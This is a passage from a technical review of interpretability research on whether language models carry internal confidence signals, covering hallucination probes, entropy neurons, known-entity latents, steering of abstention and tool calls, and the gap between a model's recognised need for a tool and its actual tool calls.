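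### Associated and unassociated hallucinations

Even a signal private to the model might not indicate whether its answer is right. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025; later revised) argues that hidden states mainly reflect whether the model is recalling something about the subject. Recall can produce a wrong answer as easily as a right one.

Their example is Barack Obama, whose name often appears near "Chicago" in training text. That association leads a model to complete "Barack Obama studied in the city of" with "Chicago". They count this as correct, although Obama taught in Chicago and studied elsewhere. The same association can lead the model to answer "Chicago" for "Barack Obama was born in the city of", when the correct answer is Honolulu. By contrast, a model with no information about a Brenda Johnston might say that she was born in Portland,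 a guess that depends little on her name.

To sort errors into these two kinds, they gave LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B-v0.3 12,293 fill-in-the-blank prompts built from Wikidata, a public database of facts. The procedure had three steps:

1. They compared each answer with the database and set the correct ones aside as factual associations.
2. For each prompt, they blocked attention from the subject's tokens. Attention is the part of each layer that brings in information from earlier tokens, so this cut the name off from the place where the model predicts the answer. They then measured how far the probabilities for the next token moved.
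3. They took the average movement over correct answers as a threshold. A wrong answer above it was an associated hallucination, and one below it was an unassociated hallucination.

The measure of movement was the Jensen–Shannon divergence. For probabilities P before blocking and Q after, with M as their average, it is

JS(P, Q) = ½ Σ P log(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log(Q/M)

It is zero when blocking changes nothing and grows as the prediction depends more on the subject.

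LLaMA gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated hallucinations and 7,381 unassociated ones. Mistral's counts were similar, at 3,354, 1,284 and 7,655. Cheang and colleagues then trained separate detectors for the two kinds of error, each on 1,000 correct answers and 1,000 errors. The AUROCs were:

| Detector | LLaMA, associated | LLaMA, unassociated | Mistral, associated | Mistral, unassociated |
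|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden state at the last prompt token | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.92 |
| Hidden state at the subject | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| Attention to the subject | 0.58 | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.87 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
| Wikipedia page views of the subject | 0.48 | 0.87 | 0.52 | 0.84 |

The last row uses page views, which involve no language model, to control for fame. Page views detect LLaMA's unassociated hallucinations with an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.93 for the best probe. On associated hallucinations, page views and answer probabilities are at chance, and the hidden states do somewhat better but still poorly.

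The sorting method probably explains some of this gap. It labels an error "associated" if blocking affects it at least as strongly as it affects the average correct answer, so these errors were always likely to resemble correct answers. Cheang and colleagues acknowledge that the labels partly determine the attention results. As a check, they corrupted the hidden states at the subject and at the last token instead, and associated hallucinations again behaved like correct answers.

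A study that sorted errors differently also provides independent support. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) sampled 30 answers to each trivia question and trained probes to recognise the pattern of answers. Across four models, the probes' AUROCs were 0.84 to 0.90 for identifying questions that drew more than ten different answers, but only 0.59 to 0.67 for questions where the model mostly repeated the same wrong answer.

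Refusal training had the same limit. Cheang and colleagues trained LLaMA to refuse 1,000 prompts that had produced unassociated hallucinations and to keep its correct answers to 1,000 others. The model then refused 82% of new prompts that had produced unassociated hallucinations, but only 28% of those that had produced associated ones. It also refused 29.5% of the prompts it had answered correctly, so it was no more likely to refuse an associated hallucination than a correct answer. Training directly on associated hallucinations raised their refusal rate to only 33%.

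A search trigger that reads the same hidden states would miss the same errors. It would search for Brenda Johnston's birthplace but let the model answer confidently about Obama's. Associated hallucinations are only 16% of LLaMA's errors overall, but they are more common for the subjects people are likely to ask about. In the group of most-viewed subjects, 52% of answers were correct, 14% were associated hallucinations and 34% were unassociated.

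Suppose a search trigger fired on those popular subjects as often as the first refusal-trained model refused. Out of 100 questions, it would search on about 47, including 15 that the model would have answered correctly. It would miss about 16 errors, 10 of which would be associated hallucinations, the kind of error that sounds best informed.

### Correctness and the model's own judgement

*Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (Lu, 2026) examines a related problem. A probe trained to detect whether a model's answer is correct could instead be detecting whether the model would later call that answer correct if asked. The two usually match when the answer is correct, and they differ only when the model rejects a right answer or endorses a wrong one.

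Lu sampled eight answers per question from four models of up to 14 billion parameters and kept one right and one wrong answer for each question. The models then judged their own answers, and Lu kept only the pairs with clear verdicts. Lu took the hidden states from the end of each answer, before the model had seen the request for a verdict, and used the average difference between the hidden states of right and wrong answers as a direction. Lu fitted this direction on maths questions and tested it on questions about film actors, then did the reverse.

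In all eight tests, this direction tended to rank wrong answers that the model endorsed above right answers that it rejected, with AUROCs from 0.57 to 0.87. The training labels marked only whether an answer was correct, but the direction followed the model's judgement when the two conflicted. Lu deliberately selected these conflicts, so the sample doesn't show how often this happens in normal use. The method also relies on simple averages, and a more flexible probe might do better.

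This result partly supports the idea of an internal confidence signal, because something in the hidden states predicts the model's verdict on its answer before anyone asks for it, and this signal carries over from maths to films. But the signal matches the model's endorsement of its answer more closely than the answer's accuracy, so a tool-use trigger built on it would again fail to fire when the model endorses a wrong answer.

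### Transfer to other tasks

If a model has a universal confidence signal, a probe trained on one kind of question should also work on another. Evidence for this was mixed in 2024. Orgad and colleagues trained probes on each of ten datasets and tested them on the others. The probes rarely beat a baseline computed from output probabilities, even though the scoring counted a reversed signal as a success. Most scores were above 0.5, but that scoring makes them weaker evidence of partial transfer. Probes did transfer between tasks that need similar skills, such as recalling facts, and the researchers concluded that models have many "skill-specific" signals of truthfulness.

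Others thought the training data was too narrow. *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (2024) proposed training one probe on many varied datasets, in the hope that only a general signal would fit them all.

Later work mostly confirmed the failure. Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, used seven datasets and found that probes transferred among three sets of factual questions, but not between those sets and biology or maths. Training on six datasets and testing on the seventh didn't fix this, and neither did combining the six separate directions. Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025), in *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?*, partly confirmed earlier successes on ready-made true and false statements, but found that probes generalised poorly to text the model had written.

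Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) gave the main rebuttal in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*. They point out that a probe trained on one domain may fail elsewhere because it learned a feature specific to that domain, even if a general truth direction also exists. In Llama-3.3-70B, probes for five types of truth, from definitions to ethics, transferred well to one another but scored only about 0.55 on cases where the model changed its answer to please the user. A single probe trained on all the domains did well on each.

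These results conflict less than they seem to, because the joint probe had seen examples from every domain it was tested on, whereas Azizian and colleagues held the test domain out. Both results are consistent with one probe covering many domains if its training data does, but possibly failing on a domain it wasn't trained on. Ying and colleagues also studied whether statements are true or honest, not whether the model will answer a question correctly. For a search trigger, it is safest to assume that a probe trained on trivia needs new labelled examples before it is used on maths or medicine.

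### Training on artificial uncertainty

New labels are hard to get for strong models, which make few errors on the available questions. Hager, Zeng and Andrews (2026), in *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models*, tried to get around this by making the model worse on purpose. They used two methods:

- Dropout sets random values in the attention layers to zero.
- Unlearning trains the model to do worse on chosen questions.

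They trained a probe on the weakened model's hidden states for 1,000 easy questions, then applied it to the original model on hard ones. The original model's answers did not change.

They tested three models of 8 to 14 billion parameters on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Dropout improved the Brier score in 11 of the 12 combinations of model, benchmark and probe position (before or after the answer). The largest gain was for Llama-3.1-8B on GPQA, with the probe placed before the answer. An ordinary probe had a Brier score of 0.719 there, because it assigned high confidence to nearly every question while the model was right only 25% of the time. Dropout training reduced the score to 0.267.

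That is a big improvement but not a good score, since predicting 25% for every question would have scored 0.19. The gains came almost entirely from calibration, and AUROC fell in half the comparisons. The dropout-trained probes had AUROCs between 0.49 and 0.59 when read before the answer, which is close to guessing. Hager and colleagues say the method is unlikely to improve ranking much. A trigger trained this way would correctly search more often on hard material, but it would be poor at identifying which of the hard questions needed a search.

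### Many directions for one label

Many different directions in a model's activations can predict the same label, so a successful probe doesn't establish that the model has one signal in one place, like the neuron that lights up in Karpathy's description.

Suppose two numbers in a hidden state always have the same value. A probe with weights (1, 0) reads only the first and one with weights (0, 1) reads only the second, yet they give identical scores on every question. Real hidden states have thousands of numbers, many of which move together, so many different probes can give almost identical scores. The penalty on large weights determines which of these probes training produces, regardless of which numbers later layers use.

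It also follows that two directions at right angles may carry the same information. Cosine similarity, the usual measure of the angle between two weight vectors, is 0 for (1, 0) and (0, 1). Ying and colleagues use a version that takes account of how the data vary:

cos(a, b) = aᵀΣb / √(aᵀΣa · bᵀΣb)

Here Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each number varies and which numbers vary together. In the example all its entries are equal, and the similarity is 1. Across pairs of datasets, this measure explained 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred, compared with 56% for the ordinary one. Azizian and colleagues used the ordinary measure, so their evidence that directions are nearly at right angles is weaker than it looks, but the transfer failures they found don't depend on that measure.

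Ying and colleagues also showed the redundancy directly. They trained a probe on all their domains, removed its direction from the hidden states, trained another probe on what was left, and repeated the process. The first five directions were at right angles to one another, and each accurately separated true from false in every domain, so there is no reason to single out one of them as the truth direction.

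Even if a vector reliably steers a model's behaviour, that doesn't by itself show that the model uses that vector to represent the concept. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) found, in two models and for five traits, that geometrically different vectors changed behaviour in the same way.

All this is compatible with the signal being real. Ying and colleagues argue that models have both general and domain-specific directions, and that the specific ones affect behaviour more. When they steered Llama-3.1-8B on factual questions, most domain-specific directions slightly widened the gap in log-probability between right and wrong answers, by 0.05 on average, while the general direction narrowed it by 0.07. They suggest that the general direction may be a blend of specific ones that a probe can read but the network doesn't use. Ashuach and colleagues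 reach a compatible view after comparing models and finding a private signal for facts but none for maths. If these accounts are right, there is no single uncertainty neuron to connect to a search tool, and a connection that works for factual recall may not work for arithmetic.

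## Interventions that change confidence inside the network

A probe only detects a signal. To find out whether the model uses it, researchers change the signal while the model runs and check whether the model's behaviour changes. They can do this by steering, switching off part of the network, or copying a hidden state from one run into another. Inserting sentences that express confidence or doubt into the text is also an intervention, but it changes the model's input rather than one particular internal signal.

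Interventions also have weaknesses. A large enough change to a model's activations in almost any direction disrupts the model, and a direction that can change a behaviour may still play no part in that behaviour in normal use.

### Neurons that flatten the output distribution

Karpathy imagined a neuron that activates when the model is uncertain. Language models do have neurons that regulate confidence, but in the next token rather than in facts. In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) studied these "entropy neurons" in the last layer of several models. Earlier researchers had noticed that a few neurons in GPT-2 have very large output weights but hardly favour any token over another. This is odd because training penalises large weights, so they should persist only if they do something useful.

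Entropy neurons work through layer normalisation, which rescales the last hidden state to a standard size before the model compares it with its stored token vectors. An entropy neuron adds a component in a direction that has almost no direct effect on the token scores. This makes the hidden state longer, so the rescaling shrinks the part that determines the scores. The scores move closer together, but their order stays the same.

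Suppose a hidden state of length 1 gives two tokens scores of 2 and 0, and so probabilities of 88% and 12%. The neuron adds a component of length 1.73 at right angles to that state, which brings the total length to 2. Rescaling the state back to length 1 halves the scores to 1 and 0, so the first token's probability falls to 73% but it still ranks above the second, at 27%.

To test this account, Stolfo and colleagues fixed a neuron's activity at its average over 25,600 tokens of web text and measured how much the model's prediction error changed. Then they did the same while holding the rescaling factor constant. Holding the factor constant removed much of the effect for six entropy neurons in GPT-2 Small, but made no significant difference for 100 randomly chosen neurons.

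They also found that one of these neurons becomes more active when text repeats. GPT-2 Small predicts the second copy of a repeated 100-token passage very confidently. Capping the neuron at its average activity from the first copy reduced the entropy of the output by up to 70%, so the neuron had been lowering the model's confidence. Lower confidence slightly increases the penalty when the prediction is right but avoids a large one when it is wrong. The neuron's activity fell when the researchers disabled three attention heads that detect repetition, so it responds to a signal from earlier layers.

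Stolfo and colleagues found entropy neurons in GPT-2, Pythia, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and LLaMA2 7B. These models all came out by early 2024 and have at most 7 billion parameters, so the finding is not evidence about current frontier models.

Entropy neurons are a poor candidate for linking confidence to tool use. They rarely change the top token, so if the program always picks the most probable token, they will rarely turn an answer into a search. If the program samples, a flatter distribution makes the search marker more likely, but it also makes other improbable tokens more likely. The spread these neurons control may also reflect uncertainty about wording, as in the "Canberra" example, rather than about the facts.

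### Known and unknown names

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for a signal closer to factual knowledge. They used sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that rewrite each hidden state x as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

x ≈ b + Σⱼ aⱼdⱼ

Here b is a constant vector, dⱼ is one direction in the dictionary, and aⱼ measures how strongly that direction is present. Most of the aⱼ are zero. Researchers call each dictionary entry a latent, and many latents match a recognisable concept. Increasing aⱼ is the same as steering along dⱼ.

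They asked Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They dropped the rest. They scored each latent by taking the share of known names on which it was active and subtracting the share of unknown names on which it was active, or the reverse. They kept the latents that scored high on all four types of name.

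The best latents were in the middle layers. In Gemma 2 2B, one latent is active on "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men", and another is active on "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men".

Ferrando and colleagues steered the chat version of Gemma 2 2B on 100 questions about unknown names. Strengthening the unknown-name latent made the model refuse almost every time. It also made the model refuse a separate question about a famous basketball player. Strengthening the known-name latent reduced refusals only slightly, but it could make the model invent facts. For example, the model gave false details about a made-up player called Wilson Brown, whom it had declined to answer about without steering.

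These pushes were about twice the length of the hidden state, so the researchers also steered with ten random latents at the same strength for comparison. More reassuringly, refusals fell a lot when they used no push and instead edited the weights so that no layer could write along the unknown-name direction.

This result is some of the best evidence for Karpathy's guess. The autoencoders were trained on the base model, which had no refusal training, yet their latents controlled refusal in the chat model. Fine-tuning seems to have connected a new behaviour to a signal the base model already had.

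The signal also affects recall. Certain attention heads in the later layers fetch facts about a name, and they attend more to names the model recognises. Steering with the unknown-name latent reduced that attention even for familiar names, and steering with the known-name latent increased it. Steering had less effect on the model's own reports, moving them only slightly in the expected direction. When asked whether it was sure it knew a name, the model was biased towards "yes" even for unknown names.

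A model can recognise a name without being able to answer a particular question about it, so Ferrando and colleagues searched separately for latents that distinguish right answers from wrong ones when the model doesn't refuse. The best one in the older Gemma 2B chat model had an AUROC of 0.73. It is also active on ordinary text about missing information, such as news that the cause of a fire is still under investigation. Both findings come from reading the latent's activity, so they don't show that it influences the answer.

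### Refusal as the default

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, 2025) describes a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers traced which internal features activate or suppress one another on a given prompt, and tested some of those links by suppressing features. In their account, a "can't answer" response is active by default. When a question mentions someone familiar, such as Michael Jordan, "known entity" features suppress that response and the model answers.

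The account also explains some hallucinations. In one of its examples, Andrej Karpathy's name can be familiar enough to switch off the refusal even if the model lacks the fact it was asked for, and the model then makes something up.

Unlike in the fault Karpathy described in his lecture, the signal here does affect the model's behaviour. But it tracks familiarity, which is only a rough guide to whether the model knows the fact. A search tool connected to the same signal would probably miss many of the associated hallucinations that Cheang and colleagues found.

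The evidence across models is encouraging but limited. Ferrando and colleagues saw similar patterns in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, though the effects were weaker than in the 2-billion-parameter model. Anthropic's result adds some support because it agrees with theirs despite coming from a commercial model and a different method. But Anthropic's method doesn't explain what causes the model's attention patterns, and Ferrando and colleagues found much of the effect in attention. All of these models date from 2024.

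### Where a P(IK) reading comes from

A confidence signal could come from a separate part of the network that monitors the answer, or from the machinery that produces the answer. Teplica, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SCIURus*, tested this with probes for P(IK), the estimated chance that the model will answer correctly, in eight Llama and Gemma models of 2 to 13 billion parameters. Their main method, causal tracing, uses three runs of the same question:

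1. In the clean run, the model reads the question normally.
2. In the corrupted run, zeros replace the input vectors for the name in the question, so the model can't tell who or what it is about.
3. The restored run is like the corrupted one, except that the researchers copy in one hidden state from the clean run.

If restoring a hidden state brings the right answer back, that location carries information the answer needs. Teplica and colleagues compared the effect of each restoration on m, the probability of the correct first token, with its effect on p, the probe's estimate. If both depend on the same parts of the network, they should recover in proportion:

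(m_restored − m_corrupted) / (m_clean − m_corrupted) = (p_restored − p_corrupted) / (p_clean − p_corrupted)

For example, suppose corruption lowers m from 0.80 to 0.10 and p from 0.90 to 0.30. If restoring one hidden state brings p halfway back, to 0.60, m should also return halfway, to 0.45. On a sample of simple factual questions, this rule explained more than 60% of the variation in m in most cases. Switching off whole components gave a looser match, with a median of 33%, but the match was better than chance in 36 of 38 combinations of model and dataset.

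On factual questions, the probe's reading seems to come largely from the process of recalling the answer. This fits Ashuach and colleagues' finding that a model's private signal appears for facts but not for maths. It may also explain why probes miss confident errors, since faulty recall can distort the confidence reading too. In one example where a model was confidently wrong, the probe seemed to track the computation that led to the wrong answer.

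Because the probe isn't part of the model, these interventions show what the probe's reading depends on, but they can't show that the model uses the information the probe reads.

### Four phases on confidence and abstention

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, tested use directly. Working mostly at Google DeepMind, they turned 1,000 factual questions from the SimpleQA benchmark into multiple-choice questions with four options, and ran the experiment in four phases:

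1. The models answered with no option to decline, which gave a measure of confidence before abstention was possible.
2. The same questions came with a fifth option, to abstain. The prompt warned that some questions might have no correct answer, although all of them did have one.
3. The researchers steered Gemma 3 27B while it answered 500 of the questions with the abstain option available.
4. The prompt told the models to abstain if their confidence was below a threshold, which ran from 0% to 100% in steps of 10.

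The researchers tested GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B in the other phases. The main measure was calibrated confidence, the output probability of the chosen option after an adjustment fitted on 1,000 other questions. They also measured verbal confidence by showing each model its own answer in a separate prompt and asking it to pick one of ten phrases, from "No chance" to "Almost certain".

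In Phase 2, GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of questions. To find out what predicted this, Kumaran and colleagues fitted a logistic regression:

P(abstain) = σ(β₀ + β₁ · confidence + β₂ · ease), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

Confidence is the calibrated value from Phase 1, and ease is how often GPT-4o got the question right over 20 runs with the options shuffled. The model's implicit threshold is the confidence at which it abstains half the time, where the sum in brackets is zero. For Gemma, the sum was 2.692 − 5.575 × confidence − 0.837 × ease, which gives a threshold of about 0.38 at the average ease of 0.66. GPT-4o's threshold was much higher, at about 0.77.

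Confidence predicted GPT-4o's abstentions far better than how easy the question was, its topic and wording, or how much relevant text a Wikipedia search returned, with a standardised effect roughly ten times as large. But confidence alone gave a pseudo-R² (a rough measure of fit, from 0 to 1) of only 0.106, which leaves much of the variation in abstentions unexplained.

GPT-4o wasn't very selective about when it abstained either. It declined more than half the questions, but its accuracy on the rest was only 69.1%, up from 63.7% on the full set. If the option to abstain didn't otherwise change its answers, it would have been right on about 60% of the questions it declined. A search tool triggered by abstention would therefore run mostly on questions the model could have answered correctly without it.

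Phase 4 showed that instructions can move the threshold. Confidence from Phase 1 still predicted abstention well, and adding it to a statistical model that used only the instructed threshold raised the pseudo-R² for GPT-4o from 0.11 to 0.24. The last column below gives the instructed threshold at which each language model would abstain half the time if its confidence were 80%. A well-calibrated model that followed the instruction exactly would have a value of 80%.

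| Model | Accuracy, Phase 1 | Abstention, Phase 2 | Implicit threshold, Phase 2 | Even split at 80% confidence, Phase 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 63.7% | 56.6% | 77% | 46% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 55.1% | 27.2% | 38% | 54% |
| DeepSeek 671B | 67.7% | 82.0% | 74% | 76% |
| Qwen 80B | 65.8% | 43.8% | 68% | 67% |

All four models abstained more readily than the instruction required, GPT-4o by a wide margin. In Phase 4, abstaining meant asking an "oracle" model for advice, which is the closest thing in the experiment to a tool call. The extra abstention may be reasonable, since a model should ask every time if the oracle is always right and asking carries no penalty. The models never received any advice, so the experiment can't show whether they weigh the value of help against the drawbacks of asking.

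Abstention also depended on the prompt's wording. The prompt used for GPT-4o produced few abstentions in Gemma, so the researchers tried 20 paraphrases and used one that made Gemma abstain every time at a threshold of 100%. They left out Llama 3.1 70B because it abstained on only 4% of questions in Phase 2. The finding that confidence predicted abstention in every model therefore covers only models that could be made to abstain fairly often.

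### Steering abstention in Gemma

For Phase 3, Kumaran and colleagues built a steering vector from Gemma's hidden states at the last prompt token. They took questions that Gemma had answered correctly and ranked them by margin, which is the probability of the best real option minus the probability of abstaining. The vector was the average hidden state of 25 high-margin questions minus the average of 25 low-margin ones. They added it to raise confidence and subtracted it to lower confidence. At full strength, the change was 6% of the hidden state's length, far smaller than the one Ferrando and colleagues used.

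Without steering, Gemma abstained on about 28% of these questions. Averaged over layers 30 to 40, it abstained on 66.5% with the strongest steering towards low confidence and 7.0% with the strongest steering towards high confidence. The experiment compared these results with unsteered runs, not with runs steered by random vectors, but a general disturbance would be unlikely to raise abstention in one direction and lower it in the other so smoothly.

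Steering had a much larger effect on how often Gemma answered than on which questions it answered. At the low-confidence extreme, it answered 33.5% of questions and got 59.2% of those right. At the high-confidence extreme, it answered 93% and got 53.7% right. These figures imply an accuracy of about 51% on the additional questions, not far below the 59.2% at the low-confidence extreme.

The paper then uses a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate quantity. It attributes 67.1% of the effect to a shift in probability between the abstain option and the real options, and 26.2% to a change in the rule that turns confidence into abstention. These percentages aren't parts of a 100% total, because logistic effects don't add up exactly. The two indirect effects (−0.55 and −0.22) and the remaining direct effect (−0.32) sum to −1.09, while the total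 effect was −0.82.

There is a bigger problem with the 67.1%. Let m be a question's margin without steering, and let M be the change in that margin under steering. M is the paper's main mediator. Gemma always gave its most probable response, so under steering it abstained whenever

m + M < 0

The mediator, M, is therefore most of the decision, so finding that steering changes abstention through M is close to finding that the model abstains when abstaining becomes its most probable response. The changes in the two probabilities are also strongly negatively correlated (−0.89) partly because the probabilities of all the options must add up to 1.

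The steering vector has a similar problem, because it reflects how close the model was to abstaining as well as how confident it was in the answer. The high-margin questions had an average confidence of 0.64 in the best option and 0.12 in abstaining, compared with 0.29 and 0.27 for the low-margin questions. Part of the vector's effect could therefore come from making the abstain option more or less likely.

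Kumaran and colleagues have several replies:

- Gemma chose a real option and got it right in both groups, so the vector doesn't contrast answers with abstentions or right answers with wrong ones.
- Steering worked best around layer 31 of 62, well before the output.
- Controlling for how easy the questions were left the main share at about 71%.
- They used hidden states from Phase 2 on purpose, because only there does confidence feed into a decision about abstaining.

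The evidence from the middle layers is useful, but a decision to abstain could also form there. The control for ease addresses a different objection. A vector built in Phase 1, where the model has no abstain option, would have tested more cleanly whether confidence alone drives the decision. The experiment shows that a direction in the middle of the network controls abstention. The evidence that this direction represents confidence comes more from the other phases, where confidence measured without an abstain option predicted later abstentions.

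### Verbal confidence and the hidden state behind it

Verbal confidence predicted correctness less well than calibrated confidence in all four models, with AUROCs of 0.53 to 0.60 against 0.63 to 0.75 on the Phase 1 questions. The paper's calibration results give higher figures, such as 0.90 for GPT-4o. Verbal confidence still helped predict abstention in Phase 2, where adding it to a statistical model that already included calibrated confidence raised the pseudo-R² by 0.035 to 0.064. Adding calibrated confidence to verbal confidence also improved the prediction. In Phase 4, the improvement from adding verbal confidence was negligible for DeepSeek but similar to Phase 2 for the other three models.

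A poor measure of correctness can still help predict what a model will do. Kumaran and colleagues looked for a common source of verbal and calibrated confidence by training linear probes on Gemma's hidden states just before the answer in Phase 1. At layer 37, the probes explained 39% of the variation in verbal confidence and 58% of the variation in calibrated confidence. Neither measure helped predict the other once the analysis included the hidden states. The researchers conclude that both measures partly reflect a richer internal state.

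The hidden states contain more information about the model's confidence than the two confidence measures do, but no more about whether its answers are correct. A probe for correctness on these states reached an AUROC of only 0.59, about the same as calibrated confidence. The states came from a phase with no abstain option, yet they predicted Phase 2 abstentions with an AUROC of 0.77 after the researchers accounted for both confidence measures, and nobody knows what this extra information is.

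The probes detected neither measure at the last token of the question, before the options. The confidence in this experiment seems to form when the model compares the options. A model deciding whether to search usually has no list of possible answers to compare, so the result may not apply directly to that decision.

### Steering which tool a model selects

In *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared steering with random vectors, a control that would have helped with the Gemma result. (They are a different team from the one behind *To Call or Not to Call*.) For each tool, they averaged the hidden states at the last prompt token over two or three example requests. They then subtracted one tool's average from another's to get a direction for steering from the first tool to the second. On a list of 15 invented tools, steering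 made eight models of 4 to 27 billion parameters write the target tool's full name in 56% to 78% of test pairs. Random vectors of the same length switched the tool in at most 3 of 210 pairs at any layer tested.

Steering might only raise the score of the tool's name, just as the Gemma vector might only raise the score of the abstain option. To test this, the researchers built an "output direction" that only raises that score and compared it with steering at different depths in three models. The output direction worked at least as well as steering near the last layer, but steering switched more calls in the middle layers. When they removed the part of the steering direction that raises the name's score, 92% to 100% of the switches still occurred in the middle layers where steering had its largest advantage, but at most 2 of 210 pairs switched at the last layer. Some of the choice of tool is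 therefore made before the model prepares the name.

The conference abstract of *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* gave success rates of 77% to 100% and attributed nearly all the effect to the output direction. The later figures are lower, probably because only a full match of the tool's name counts as a success. Matching only the first token is easier when several names start with "get".

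The abstract also suggested that pretraining forms a representation of the right tool and later training "wires it to the output", because the right tool could be read from base models' hidden states even though these models rarely wrote the correct call. This is Karpathy's idea applied to tools. The later version makes a weaker claim. A text encoder that sees only the request identifies the right tool about as well as the hidden states do, so the information read from the hidden states may just be the topic of the request.

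Choosing a tool is a different problem from deciding whether one is needed. In the main experiment, the prompt already contained the start of a tool call, so the model had to name a tool. Whether a tool is needed depends on both the request and the model, while the right choice of tool depends mostly on the request. For example, a question about the weather calls for the weather tool whichever model is used.

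*Tunable Tool-Call Rates in LLM Agents via Representation Steering* (2026) studies whether a model calls a tool at all. Across five models, stronger steering raised the share of questions with a tool call from near zero to near one, and the models still mostly picked a suitable tool. Directions for calling a tool also transferred well to new domains, which suggests that they share a general component. So the output end of the connection Karpathy imagined seems to exist. But changing the overall call rate doesn't show that uncertainty normally controls this direction, or that the extra calls go to questions the model would get wrong.

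### One signal or several

Some of these mechanisms may be stages of a single process. Recognising a name increases attention to it, attention helps later layers retrieve facts, and a retrieved fact makes one answer much more probable than the rest. Familiarity, a P(IK) reading and output-probability confidence would then usually agree, because each depends on the stage before it. They would disagree when a familiar name leads to the wrong fact, or when the model retrieves the right fact but could word the answer in several ways.

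In Gemma 3 27B, hidden states predicted verbal confidence best around layers 37 to 40 and less well after that, but they predicted calibrated confidence increasingly well up to the last layer. The two measures also contributed separately to abstention. These results suggest at least two partly independent signals, although both could draw on the same earlier information.

Entropy neurons seem to adjust how confident the model's output is rather than measure what the model knows, since they respond to conditions such as repeated text. The tool-call direction also differs from a measure of knowledge, because it concerns an action. No experiment covered here steered a model's confidence and then counted its searches, so the link between the two is still a guess. If steering did produce more searches, the Gemma result gives some reason to doubt that they would be on the questions that need them.

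## Whether models' own tool calls follow their confidence

Researchers can study the link between confidence and tool use by letting the model decide when to call a tool, then checking whether it calls one for the questions it would get wrong without it. This doesn't require changing anything inside the network.

This requires knowing which questions need a tool. Earlier work mostly relied on people or a strong language model to label them, so every model got the same labels.

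### Ten attempts per question

*Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, by Yize Cheng and colleagues at the University of Maryland, defines the need for a tool separately for each model. The model answers each question ten times without tools, with some randomness in the sampling. It counts as needing a tool for a question if any of the ten answers is wrong.

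The model then answers again with a tool available, and the researchers record whether it calls the tool. The tool is a calculator for 4,000 generated arithmetic problems and a search tool for the 817 factual questions in TruthfulQA. The last column below, calculated from their counts, gives the correlation between needing the tool and calling it. It would be 1 if the model called the tool exactly when it needed it, and 0 if need and calls were unrelated.

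| Model and task | Needed, not called | Called, not needed | Total mismatch | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, arithmetic | 3.5% | 38.2% | 41.7% | 0.22 |
| Qwen3-4B, arithmetic | 14.5% | 12.0% | 26.5% | 0.16 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, arithmetic | 30.1% | 8.4% | 38.5% | 0.15 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, arithmetic | 39.0% | 15.0% | 54.0% | −0.07 |
| Qwen3-8B, TruthfulQA | 17.9% | 13.2% | 31.1% | 0.15 |
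| Qwen3-4B, TruthfulQA | 18.7% | 23.1% | 41.8% | 0.06 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, TruthfulQA | 15.9% | 14.9% | 30.8% | 0.23 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, TruthfulQA | 20.1% | 12.7% | 32.8% | 0.10 |

These errors include both unnecessary tool calls and missed ones. Qwen3-8B used the calculator far too often but searched too little. Llama-3.2-3B used the calculator on 25% of the problems where it needed one and 31% of those where it didn't.

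The mismatch rates probably overstate the harm. A model that gets a question right 95% of the time has a 40% chance of making at least one error in ten attempts, so it would usually answer many of the questions counted as needing a tool correctly without one. When Cheng and colleagues increased the number of attempts from 5 to 15, the average share of arithmetic problems counted as needing a tool rose from 26% to 35%. An unnecessary call also counts as an error even if the calculator is free and gives the same answer. The low correlations are more worrying because they suggest the calls have little to do with need.

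### The knowing-doing gap

To find out where the mismatch arises, Cheng and colleagues trained their probes on hidden states from the end of the prompt to predict whether the model needed a tool and whether it would call one. They scored each probe by the correlation between its predictions and the true labels on held-out questions.

The need probes worked fairly well on arithmetic, with correlations above 0.4 across much of the middle and later layers in most models, but they reached that level in far fewer places on TruthfulQA. The call probes passed 0.4 almost everywhere on both tasks. In Llama-3.1-70B, the need probe reached 0.4 at 86% of tested positions on arithmetic and 40% on TruthfulQA, while the call probe did so at 99% and 90%.

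In some middle layers, the directions of the two probes were moderately similar, especially for the Qwen models on arithmetic. In the late layers at the last prompt token, where the model produces its next token, they were nearly at right angles. In the last layer of the 70-billion-parameter model, their cosine similarity was −0.018 on arithmetic and 0.026 on TruthfulQA.

Finally, for each question, they compared whether a tool was needed, what the need probe predicted, and whether the model called a tool. In most cases where the need and the call didn't match, the probe was right about the need but the model didn't act accordingly, even when the probe was very confident. They called this a "knowing-doing gap", meaning that the model usually recognises that it needs a tool but fails to call one.

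### How much of the gap comes from the method

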